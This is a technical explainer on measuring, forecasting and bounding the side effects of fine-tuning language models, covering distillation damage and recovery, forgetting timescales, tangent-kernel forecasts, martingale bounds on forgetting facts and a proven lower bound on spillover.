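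### Comparing side effects at equal gain

Comparing the side effects of two training methods is informative only if both have taught the model about as much of the new task, because a method that barely trains the model has few side effects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues make this argument about safety and illustrate it with SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the weight changes after training to preserve the model's safety training. For each fine-tuning task, they selected the most accurate LoRA checkpoint and two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the safest and the most accurate. They then counted each checkpoint's harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

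| Fine-tuning task | Model | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Base model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| School maths | LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| School maths | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| School maths | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Science questions | Base model | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Science questions | LoRA | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Science questions | SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |
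| Science questions | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

Judging SafeLoRA by its safest checkpoint overstates its benefit on school maths, because that checkpoint gained less than 4 points of accuracy, while LoRA gained more than 22. The fair comparison is with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, which nearly matched LoRA's accuracy and gave less than half as many harmful answers, so SafeLoRA did help on maths. It didn't help on science questions, where its most accurate checkpoint was both less accurate and more harmful than LoRA's. Its safest checkpoint there gave about six fewer harmful answers but was 6 points less accurate.

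The learning rate can distort a comparison just as badly. Cho and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model at five learning rates on 1,024 examples of a Chinese task, judging the stance a text takes. At 0.0000001 the model gained 12.0 points on the task and kept 97.0% of its previously correct answers on unrelated tasks. At 0.000003 it gained 9.7 points and kept 82.2%. At 0.00001 it got worse at the new task and kept only 32.9%. If the second run were the baseline, a new method that gained 12 points and kept 97% would look much better than ordinary fine-tuning, even though the first run did equally well with only a lower learning rate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce general degradation at comparable performance on the target task.

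The developer should therefore train each method at several learning rates, plot the side effect against the gain on the target task, and compare the methods where their gains are equal. Each setting needs several runs because the measured gain can be noisy. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, two runs at one intermediate learning rate gave a gain of 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.1.

### Training on another model's answers

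When a score falls, the model may have lost the tested ability or merely stopped using it. The difference matters to a developer who wants the ability back, or who trained the model to stop doing something dangerous.

In 2026, researchers measured spillover loss by using LoRA to train several "student" models on a different "teacher" model's answers to ordinary chat requests from the Alpaca dataset. They tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Some students became much worse at MATH-500 and Olympiad problems, which require long chains of reasoning, and within MATH-500 scores fell more on the harder problems. The size of the drop varied a lot between student-teacher pairs. With 200 problems, the standard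 error of a score near 50% is 3.5 points, so small differences between pairs may be due to chance.

Removing the maths problems from the chat data made no difference. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also hurt Qwen students, which are weaker than either, so copying a weak teacher's mistakes does not fully explain the damage. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less damage than training on its chat answers, even though the lists were less probable under the student model. The damage therefore does not seem to come simply from the student having to change a great deal to fit improbable text.

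The researchers then checked whether training had only added noise to the weights. They trained each student on an even mixture of its own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. With the mode A label in its instructions, a student did as well as before, but with the mode B label it was worse at maths. Both tests used the same weights, so general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

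They attribute this to the student taking on the teacher's style of reasoning, which it has never learned to reason well in. Two further results support this explanation. Students scored higher when their answers started with some text from the original model. When students that can reason at length before answering were trained only on answers without reasoning, they lost less ability once the reasoning was switched back on.

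The strongest evidence came from a recovery test, in which the researchers briefly trained the damaged students on chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. This usually restored their maths scores quickly. A few chat answers unrelated to the maths benchmarks could hardly have taught a model to solve Olympiad problems, so the ability must still have been there.

The recovery wasn't always complete. Training that changed all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama student damaged it in both modes, and it recovered only partly. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems restored some students but not others. Allowing one damaged student up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem narrowed the gap between it and the original model but didn't close it.

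*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides a partial check on a different task. It fine-tuned a small Qwen model to show a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, using answers written by GPT-4.1. Before training, either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model rewrote those answers. The Qwen model kept more of its score on GPQA, a hard science test, when it had rewritten the answers itself. But it also acquired the trait less strongly, so the comparison isn't at equal gain, and some of the benefit may come from having learned less.

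### Two timescales of forgetting

A recovery test that succeeds after a short run might fail after a longer one. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each symbol can be written as any of six pairs of simpler symbols, and repeating this over four levels produces a sequence of 16 tokens. They trained a network with 12.6 million parameters on the full language for a million steps, then fine-tuned it for up to ten million more on text that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. Nothing in the fine-tuning penalised the other three.

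Before fine-tuning, about half of the phrases the network chose in its own writing were ones that would later be deleted. That share soon fell almost to zero. Luo and colleagues also replaced a phrase in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal states before and after the replacement. The two states stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more steps than it took the network to stop writing the deleted phrases, and the network could still use those phrases to predict what came next.

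The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η. The time until the network stopped writing the deleted phrases was proportional to 1/η, and the time until it stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². This would be expected if the training data push the network away from writing the phrases, while its understanding of them degrades through random drift. Steps that all push a parameter in the same direction move it a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, but random steps partly cancel and move it only about η√t.

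To test this account, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The network's understanding still decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the parameters towards θ0 during fine-tuning slowed or prevented the decay, and the network still stopped writing the deleted phrases as quickly as it did without the pull.

They also ran a recovery test, retraining the network on the full language from different points in the fine-tuning. A network that had stopped writing the deleted phrases but still understood them relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Most of this advantage disappeared once the network no longer understood the phrases. But relearning began to slow while the understanding was still intact, because the network had to undo a growing bias against writing the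 phrases, so slow recovery doesn't prove that an ability has been erased. This test used a single run.

The interval between the two kinds of forgetting can be short. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, and its internal handling of French began to deteriorate after about step 100. By that step it had seen about 3.3 million tokens of fine-tuning text, a thousandth of what it saw in pre-training. When they retrained it on both languages from step 100, its French came back almost immediately. When they started from step 1,000, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had only seen English took to learn it.

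The English-only model learned French faster than an untrained network because some of what it had learned from English carried over. In a recovery test, fast relearning is therefore evidence of a surviving ability only if it is faster than learning in a similar model that never had the ability.

These experiments trained the model to do only part of what it already did, which is simpler than teaching it something new. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, and found a similar separation only in limited cases. A developer can't assume that a number of steps that was safe for the bilingual model is safe for a larger one, but can run a recovery test on several saved checkpoints to see when the ability stops coming back quickly.

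## Estimating the effect before training

All of these measurements require a fine-tuned model. To get a forecast before training, a developer can use the base model's gradients and Jacobians.

### One gradient step

Call the loss on the fine-tuning set L_S, the loss on the evaluation distribution L_E, and their gradients at θ0 g_S and g_E. One step of gradient descent on the fine-tuning loss changes the parameters by −η · g_S. For a small move, a function changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the move, so

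L_E(θ1) − L_E(θ0) ≈ −η · (g_E · g_S)

If the inner product is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises the evaluation loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the evaluation loss are g_S = (3, 4) and g_E = (−2, 1). Their inner product is 3 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = −2. One gradient descent step on the fine-tuning loss with learning rate η = 0.01 therefore raises the evaluation loss by about 0.02 and lowers the fine-tuning loss by about 0.25.

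This needs only one gradient for each set of data, although computing g_E requires the correct answers for the evaluation inputs. Doan and colleagues describe GEM, an algorithm that applies the same test throughout training. It stores examples from earlier tasks, and if an update's inner product with their gradient is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the update.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Early in training, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, in the direction opposite to its gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives an estimate for this case that replaces g_S with the signs of its entries, here (1, 1). The evaluation loss in the example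 then rises by about 0.01 instead of 0.02. The choice of optimiser can also change whether the loss is predicted to rise or fall. If g_E were (−2, 1.8), plain gradient descent would lower the evaluation loss by 0.012, but the sign version would raise it by 0.002.

Larger steps need a second term:

L_E(θ1) − L_E(θ0) ≈ −η · (g_E · g_S) + ½ · η² · g_Sᵀ H g_S

H is the Hessian of the evaluation loss, the matrix that describes how the loss's gradient changes as the parameters move. If the loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction, the second term in the example is ½ × 0.0001 × 10 × 25 = 0.0125, and the total rise is 0.0325. The first term grows with η and the second with η², so the second is larger once η exceeds 0.016. If g_E had been (2, −1), the first term would have been negative, but any η above 0.016 would still have raised the evaluation loss.

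The second term also dominates when g_E is close to zero, as it is when the base model has already minimised its loss on the evaluation distribution. The first-order estimate is then close to zero for every fine-tuning set, and almost all of the increase in loss comes from the curvature. The inner product is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model will forget of what it has learned thoroughly.

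Spillover loss has no first-order term because it squares the change in outputs. After one small step it is about ½ · η² · E[ ‖J(X) g_S‖² ], so doubling the learning rate η quadruples the estimate. The estimate can be computed without correct answers for the evaluation inputs.

### A full run in the lazy regime

Over many steps, the residuals change, and so do the gradients. The end result is still easy to calculate if the Jacobians stay fixed at their base-model values, because the model is then linear in its parameters. Training is in the *lazy regime*, also called the kernel regime, when the parameters move so little that the Jacobians barely change.

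The calculation uses the tangent kernel, with both Jacobians taken at θ0:

K(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

Write K(S, S) for the table of kernel values between all pairs of fine-tuning examples, and K(x′, S) for the values between another input x′ and each of those examples. Let y be the targets. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, give the result of training to convergence with squared loss:

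f(x′; θ̂) − f(x′; θ0) = K(x′, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ (y − f(S; θ0))

The last factor is the gap between the targets and the initial outputs. Each gradient step moves the parameters along a linear combination of the fine-tuning Jacobians, so the total move is one too. Multiplying the gap by K(S, S)⁻¹ gives the coefficients of the one combination that closes the gap on every example. Multiplying those coefficients by K(x′, S) gives the effect of that move on the output at x′. K(S, S) has an inverse only if no example's Jacobian is a linear combination of the others.

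Suppose the removal firm wants to raise the price of job A from 2 to 3 but keep job B at 3, so it puts both jobs in the fine-tuning set. It uses a learning rate of 0.5.

| Job | Price before | After one step | After the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one box, no stairs | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B: one box, one flight | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C: no boxes, one flight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first step raises only the box charge, because only job A is priced wrong. This makes job B too expensive, so later steps lower the stair charge to correct job B and raise the box charge further to correct job A. The run ends with a box charge of 3 and a stair charge of 0, so the firm now does job C for free, which the one-step estimate did not predict.

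In the closed form, K(S, S) has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by the gap (1, 0) gives (2, −1). The kernel values between job C and the two examples are (0, 1), so job C's price changes by 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1.

The average of half the squared changes over a sample of evaluation inputs forecasts the spillover loss. If training includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from θ0, the formula uses K(S, S) + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the price of job C would fall by only 0.2, but the price of job A would rise by only 0.4 of the required increase.

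The calculation is harder for language models. They have an output for every possible token, so each kernel value becomes a matrix. With cross-entropy loss, the kernel still determines how the outputs change, but the outputs at the end of the run have no closed form, so the developer has to simulate the run step by step.

### The NTK overlap matrix

A developer may want to predict which pairs of tasks will interfere without calculating every output. Doan and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to split this prediction into parts that describe the old task, the new task and the overlap between them.

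They stack the Jacobians of the old task's inputs into a matrix and factor it as U Σ Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and Σ lists how strongly the old task's outputs respond to movement along each one. The new task has its own directions and strengths. The NTK overlap matrix contains the inner products between the two sets of directions:

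O = V_oldᵀ V_new

Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces of directions. A cosine of 1 means that the tasks share a direction, and if all the cosines are 0, the two spaces are orthogonal.

Doan and colleagues' measure of forgetting is 2n times the spillover loss on the old task's n inputs. With one new task and linear training, it equals

‖ Σ_old · O · M · (gap on the new task) ‖²

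M turns the gap into the distance the parameters must move along each of the new task's directions. O converts those distances into distances along the old task's directions, and Σ_old converts the results into changes in output.

Suppose job B is the old task and job A is the new one. Job B has direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41. Job A has direction (1, 0), and correcting its price takes a move of 1. The overlap between the two directions is 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees. Job B's price changes by 1.41 × 0.71 × 1 = 1, as before.

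If the model already gets the new task right, the gap is zero and even a large overlap causes no forgetting. The overlap limits the damage a given move can do. Forgetting is at most the square of the product of the old task's largest strength, the largest cosine and the distance moved. For a series of new tasks, Doan and colleagues add up one such term per task, but this total can be less than the actual forgetting. If two tasks in a row each raise an old output by 1, the squared change is 4, while the two terms can add up to only 2. Later tasks can also undo earlier damage by moving the output back.

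Each of these results is either exact or an upper limit. A related measure, *tangent-space overlap*, gives the smallest effect that a move of a given size can have on the evaluation outputs. Awasthi and colleagues use it to prove their lower bound.

### Evidence on whether fine-tuning is linear

The closed form depends on the Jacobians staying fixed. Theorists have proved that they do in infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting parameters. A real language model has finite width and starts from pre-trained parameters, so we need experiments to test whether its Jacobians stay fixed.

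Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They presented each task as a gap to fill, for example by adding "It was" and a blank to a film review. The model had to pass three tests on each task:

- The kernel alone had to reach at least 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.
- A linearised model, with the Jacobians fixed at θ0 and the parameters from ordinary fine-tuning, had to recover at least half of the improvement.
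- The kernel had to change by less than a set amount during training.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on one set of film reviews, against 89.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it scored only 56.0% against 80.3%. The researchers suggest that the TREC prompt, a single colon, didn't make the task resemble pre-training, so the model had to change more. Their theory supports this, since it predicts linear behaviour when a wide model can already nearly solve the task.

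The thresholds were chosen by hand, and a forecaster would want stricter ones. A linearised model that misses 49% of the improvement would pass the second test. The test inputs also came from the fine-tuning task, so a pass is weak evidence that the linear approximation holds on a different evaluation distribution. A developer can check whether it does with a short pilot run that ends at parameters θp. If the approximation is good, f(x; θ0) + J(x)(θp − θ0) will be close to the pilot model's real outputs on the evaluation inputs.

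In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and add a penalty on distance from θ0 to make it so. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linearised model. The bound assumes squared loss and a network whose outputs and Jacobians change smoothly near θ0. It applies to the fine-tuning inputs, not to a separate evaluation distribution, and it keeps growing with training time.

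The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On a task of classifying film reviews by sentiment, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance the parameters moved by 87%, from 2.519 to 0.336, and barely affected accuracy. But the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised outputs fell by only 17%, from 2.791 to 2.303. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the gap was 3.397, larger than with no penalty. Keeping the parameters close to θ0 therefore isn't enough to make the linear forecast accurate.

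Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that computing parts of the kernel takes little time. On a large set of Yelp reviews, fine-tuning took 46,096 seconds, while calculating the kernel for 32 training examples took 245 seconds. They used these kernels to predict which tasks the model would learn well, but didn't test predictions of side effects.

Wenger and colleagues found that practical networks can be far from the lazy regime. They measured how much the Jacobian of an image classifier changed when they moved its parameters by a distance the theory allows. The change exceeded the limit they were testing by many orders of magnitude, and by more with larger training sets.

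They also tested whether wide networks forget less, as the theory suggests. Wider image classifiers forgot less after brief training, mainly because they had learned less. When the researchers trained them fully on each task, the advantage disappeared. These networks started from random parameters, so they had more to learn than a language model that needs only a small correction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against applying infinite-width theory to ordinary networks than against linear forecasts of a short fine-tuning run.

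### A first-order model over a whole run

Su and Zhang (2026) tested such forecasts directly on language models in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They fine-tuned Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a small random batch of examples.

In most experiments, the model first learned 320 associations between invented names and four possible labels, and 64 of these associations served as protected facts. The model was then fine-tuned on 128 new associations. In other experiments, the protected facts were 64 true facts that the model already knew, and the fine-tuning set contained 256 false statements about other subjects. Fine-tuning usually lasted 40 steps.

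For each protected fact, they tracked the *margin*, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest alternative. They checked the margin every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

They build their first-order model from an actual training run, called the reference run. They nudge the parameters at one point in the run, replay the remaining steps with the same batches, and record how much each margin changes. Repeating this for eight directions gives a set of response coefficients, which the model uses to predict the effect of any other small nudge in those directions. The linear approximation is more likely to hold here than in the closed form, because the coefficients describe how the model responds during training and not just at θ0.

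The predictions were very accurate for small nudges. At a learning rate of 0.002, they correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998 across six models. But the researchers also used this model to build five forecasts about forgetting, and all five failed on new data by criteria set in advance. One failed narrowly, because its predicted probabilities of forgetting had an average error of 0.060 and the limit was 0.05. Others failed clearly. For example, a statistic meant to rank facts by how badly the model would predict them had a correlation of 0.639 with the actual errors at first, but only 0.075 on a new set of 128 facts.

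The likely reason is that training moves the parameters well beyond the range in which Su and Zhang checked the first-order model. In the smallest Qwen model, they checked it for parameter changes of up to 0.08, but they estimate that forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. That estimate is only a rough guide because it is itself a linear extrapolation, obtained by dividing the typical margin by the typical response. Even without any forgetting, random differences between batches move the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps.

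A *coupling argument* shows why this matters. Imagine running the real training process and the local model side by side, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. Inside the region where the researchers checked the model, the two take the same step except with some small probability. The forecast for any event can therefore be wrong by no more than

(probability that training leaves the region) + (sum of the error probabilities at each step)

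If the chance of a mismatch is 0.001 per step and the chance of leaving the region is 0.05, a forecast for a 40-step run is off by at most 0.09. If training is certain to leave the region, the limit on the error is at least 1, which is too large to be informative.

Better local measurements can't solve this problem. Su and Zhang prove that two training processes can agree exactly inside the region, including in their derivatives up to any chosen order, and still differ by any chosen amount in the probability of a later event. The proof allows any smooth behaviour outside the region, and real networks may be more regular than that. But a forecaster who relies on this regularity hasn't tested it with the local measurements.

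### Bounds for single facts

Su and Zhang therefore tried to answer the easier question of whether a fact is safe when the model trains on the same fine-tuning set in a different order. A new order makes each step's gradient differ randomly from its expected value. In the first-order model, the margin on the new run is the margin on the reference run plus a weighted sum of these differences. If the weights are fixed, the sum is a *martingale*, a running total whose next change averages zero whatever has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Long-established theorems bound the probability that such a total ever falls by a given amount.

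The bounds use these quantities, with illustrative values for one fact:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | the lowest margin on the reference run, minus 0.01 | 0.7 |
| R | the most that changes in the response coefficients can affect the margin | 0.2 |
| c | the largest possible change in the sum in one step | 0.05 |
| V | the estimated total variance, doubled for safety | 0.02 |
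| T | the number of steps | 40 |

Clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, guarantees the limit c. The probability that the margin reaches the danger zone is then at most

Azuma bound: exp( −(a − R)² / (2Tc²) )

Freedman bound: exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

The Azuma and Freedman bounds both require a to be larger than R. The Azuma bound assumes the worst possible variation at every step, while the Freedman bound uses the estimated variance. Su and Zhang also tested a simplified Freedman bound with R set to zero, and they set R to zero in their Azuma bound too.

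They certified a fact as safe if the bound on its probability of being forgotten was below 0.05, then usually ran training 32 more times from the same starting parameters to see how often the model forgot it. They repeated this in 112 conditions, each with its own combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. They counted a violation when the model forgot a certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed.

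| Bound | Value for the example | Share of facts certified | Conditions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Freedman | 0.0004 | 81.0% | 14 |
| Complete Freedman | 0.012 | 23.8% | 0 |
| Azuma, with R = 0 | 0.086 | 17.3% | 0 |

The shares exclude facts that the model forgot on the reference run. All 34 facts that violated the simplified bound had an R at least as large as a. On these facts, the margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times what the first-order model predicted. The model forgot none of the facts certified by the complete bound in 34,256 checks, each of one fact on one run.

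The complete bound seems to have succeeded mainly because it excludes facts with a large R. All facts with R < a survived every run, whether or not the bound certified them. The variance estimate was too low for most of these facts, but the certified ones had margins large enough to absorb the error. The exclusion is also very cautious, because most facts with a large R survived too.

Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing some of the results, so they tested it again in 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on three facts, all with a large R, but that is too few to confirm that it fails only when R is large. The test for violations is also weak for any single fact. With a bound of 0.05, a fact counted as a violation only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of 32 runs.

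The results cover LoRA with plain stochastic gradient descent over 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge's size after about ten steps. The bounds also apply only to the starting parameters for which the researchers measured them. With the same settings, one small Qwen model forgot a protected fact between 0 and 233 times, depending on the random seed.

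The measurements for a 40-step run take about as much compute as 38 ordinary runs. The alternative is to simulate the training 59 times. If the model never forgets a given fact in those runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk of forgetting it is below 5%. Either method could make sense for a company that will repeat the same update many times, for example for different customers. A developer who plans only one run can keep a copy of the base model, do the run, and test the result.

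## A lower bound on spillover

Unlike a forecast, which describes one planned run, a lower bound gives the least spillover that any run of a certain kind can cause. A developer could use one to rule out a purely local edit before trying it. Awasthi and colleagues prove such a bound for fine-tuning on a few examples with squared loss and gradient descent. It applies when training fits the examples and stays in the lazy regime, where the model is almost linear in its parameters. They know of no earlier proof that fine-tuning must change outputs elsewhere.

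### Tangent-space overlap

The matrix J_S stacks the Jacobians of the m fine-tuning examples, taken at θ0. The *fine-tuning tangent space* is the set of all parameter changes that are linear combinations of its rows. If each output has k numbers, J_S has mk rows, and the space has mk dimensions if those rows are linearly independent. For job A, whose Jacobian is (1, 0), the space consists of all changes to the box charge that leave the stair charge fixed.

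The *population tangent kernel* describes how sensitive the evaluation outputs are to each parameter move:

K_eval = E[ J(X)ᵀ J(X) ]

E averages over inputs X from the evaluation distribution. The matrix K_eval has a row and a column for each parameter, whereas the tangent kernel used for forecasts compares two inputs. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the mean squared change in the evaluation outputs is Δᵀ K_eval Δ, and the spillover loss is half of that.

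Suppose again that half of the removal firm's other jobs are like job B, with Jacobian (1, 1), and half are like job C, with Jacobian (0, 1). K_eval then has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Raising the box charge by 1 causes a mean squared change of 0.5, while raising the stair charge by 1 causes one of 1.

*Tangent-space overlap*, γ, is the smallest root-mean-square effect on the evaluation outputs of any move of length 1 within the fine-tuning tangent space. Its square is the smallest eigenvalue of K_eval restricted to that space:

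γ² = min vᵀ K_eval v, over all v of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space

Job A has only one direction to consider, so γ² = 0.5. Many parameter changes in a large model barely affect the evaluation outputs, but they reduce γ only if they lie in the tangent space. Doan and colleagues' upper limit on forgetting uses the largest cosine between two tasks' directions, because one shared direction is enough to make forgetting possible. A lower bound on spillover must use the smallest effect of any direction, because the edit might lie entirely along the direction that affects the evaluation least.

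Training on one input can change the model's output on another even when the two have no features in common. Jobs A and C share neither boxes nor stairs, but if the model also included a fixed fee, their Jacobians would be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Correcting the price of job A would then raise the fee, and therefore the price of job C, by 0.5.

### The linear case

Let r0 be the vector of initial residuals and ‖r0‖ its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Let σmax be the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a move of length 1 can cause. The paper's training loss multiplies the model's outputs by a constant α, which is 1 in ordinary fine-tuning, before comparing them with the targets.

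To fit every example in a linear model, the move Δ has to satisfy α J_S Δ = −r0. The left side has a length of at most ασmax‖Δ‖, so

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖r0‖ / (ασmax)

No edit that fits the examples can be smaller than this. Gradient descent only ever adds up multiples of the rows of J_S, so Δ lies in the fine-tuning tangent space, where every move affects the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length. Therefore

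Spill(θ̂; θ0) = ½ Δᵀ K_eval Δ ≥ ½ γ² ‖Δ‖² ≥ ½ ( γ‖r0‖ / (ασmax) )²

For job A, ‖r0‖, α and σmax are all 1, and γ² is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, which is exactly the firm's spillover loss. The published derivation omits the factor of ½ partway through, but this doesn't affect the main theorem because it has an unspecified constant in front.

The lower limit on the size of the move applies to any method of fitting the examples, but the rest of the argument assumes gradient descent. For example, raising only the surcharge for jobs without stairs would have corrected job A without spillover, but that edit lies outside the tangent space. The bound therefore shows that spillover is unavoidable with gradient descent. Another kind of edit might avoid it.

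In a linear model, the argument holds for any loss computed from the outputs, not only squared loss, because gradient descent on such a loss stays in the tangent space. It also holds if training stops before a complete fit, provided one replaces ‖r0‖/α with the length of the change training has made to the fine-tuning outputs.

Distance in parameter space doesn't reliably indicate spillover because it depends on how the model stores its parameters. If the firm stored both charges in hundredths, the same correction would move the box charge by 100 instead of 1. But γ and σmax would both be a hundred times smaller, so the bound and the actual spillover loss would still be 0.25.

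### The theorem for non-linear models

In a neural network the Jacobians change as the parameters move, so the theorem needs limits on how fast they change. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σmin, σmax | the smallest and largest change in the fine-tuning outputs from a unit move in the tangent space |
| βS | a limit on how fast J_S changes as the parameters leave θ0 |
| β | a similar limit for the Jacobians of the evaluation inputs, as a root mean square |
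| ρ0 | the distance from θ0 within which both limits hold |
| Λ | the largest root-mean-square change in the evaluation outputs from a unit move in any direction |

The theorem assumes that σmin is above zero, so that the tangent space has its full mk dimensions, and that gradient descent converges with a step size of at most c/(α²σmax²). The edit also has to be small:

‖r0‖/α ≤ c · min{ ρ0σmin²/σmax, σmin³/(βSσmax), γσmin⁴/(ΛβSσmax²), γσmin⁴/(βσmax³) }

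Under these conditions,

Spill(θ̂; θ0) ≥ c′ · ( γ‖r0‖ / (ασmax) )²

This is the linear bound with a different constant. Awasthi and colleagues say that c and c′ are universal constants, which don't depend on the model or the data, but they don't calculate the values. The theorem therefore shows how the minimum spillover depends on the overlap and the edit, but it doesn't give a number for a particular network.

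All four limits on the edit disappear in a linear model, where βS and β are zero, but they can be severe in a network. The last two shrink in proportion to the overlap γ. If those are the limits that matter, making γ ten times smaller also makes the largest allowed residual ten times smaller, and the largest spillover that the theorem can guarantee becomes 10,000 times smaller.

Similar fine-tuning examples also make the theorem's conditions harder to meet, because they make σmin small. Take two examples whose Jacobians have length 1. If the Jacobians are perpendicular, σmin and σmax are both 1. If the cosine between them is 0.99, as it might be for two phrasings of the same fact, σmin² is 0.01 and σmax² is 1.99. With everything else fixed, the third limit becomes about 20,000 times smaller. A developer who adds paraphrases to help the model learn a fact can easily violate the theorem's conditions.

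The constant α comes from earlier theory. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that multiplying a model's outputs by a large α makes its training close to that of a linear model. This doesn't help an existing model meet the conditions, because writing its output f as α times f/α divides every sensitivity in the table by α and leaves the limits on the residual unchanged.

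### The proof

Most of the proof shows that a network under these conditions behaves enough like a linear model. It starts from a convergence theorem in Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021), which treats training as a continuous flow instead of a series of steps. As long as the parameters stay within σmin/(2βS) of θ0, the smallest sensitivity of the fine-tuning outputs remains at least half its starting value. The residuals then shrink exponentially, and so does the speed of the parameters, which limits the total distance they travel. If the initial residual is small enough, that distance is at most half the radius of the region, so the parameters never leave it.

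With Telgarsky's constants, the residual must satisfy ‖r0‖/α ≤ σmin³/(24βSσmax), and the parameters move by at most 6σmax‖r0‖/(ασmin²). Awasthi and colleagues adapt this to gradient descent with finite steps, which changes the constants.

Theorists usually want an upper limit on how far the parameters move because it justifies treating the network as linear. Awasthi and colleagues add a lower limit. The sensitivity of the fine-tuning outputs to the parameters never exceeds 2σmax during fine-tuning, so the parameters must move at least ‖r0‖/(2ασmax) to bring the residual to zero. Suppose σmin is 1, σmax is 2, βS is 0.01 and α is 1. With Telgarsky's constants, ‖r0‖ can be at most about 2.08, and the parameters move between 0.25‖r0‖ and 12‖r0‖.

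The next step is to show that most of this move lies in the original tangent space. The first gradient step lies in it entirely. Later steps combine the rows of a slightly different Jacobian, so they can point partly outside. The part of each step that falls outside is proportional both to how far the Jacobian has changed and to the remaining residual. Adding up these parts over the whole run gives a total of at most

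constant · βSσmax‖r0‖² / (α²σmin⁴)

The limit on the drift grows with the square of the residual, while the minimum length of the whole move grows in proportion to the residual. Halving the edit therefore halves the minimum length but cuts the limit on the drift to a quarter. For a small enough edit, the part of the move inside the tangent space is at least ‖r0‖/(4ασmax) long.

Let Δin and Δout be the inside and outside parts of the move. In the linearised model, which keeps its Jacobians fixed at θ0, the inside part changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ‖Δin‖, as a root mean square. The outside part could cancel at most Λ‖Δout‖ of this change, and the third limit on the residual ensures that it can't cancel most of the change.

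The real network's outputs also differ from those of the linearised model. A fraction s of the way from θ0 to θ̂, the Jacobians of the evaluation inputs have changed by at most βs‖Δ‖, as a root mean square. Adding up the resulting errors along the path gives

E[ ‖f(X; θ̂) − linearised output‖² ] ≤ β²‖Δ‖⁴ / 3

The fourth limit on the residual makes this small compared with the squared change in the linearised outputs. Since ‖a + b‖² ≥ ½‖a‖² − ‖b‖², the real outputs must also change, which proves the theorem.

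### What the bound gives for Gaussian inputs

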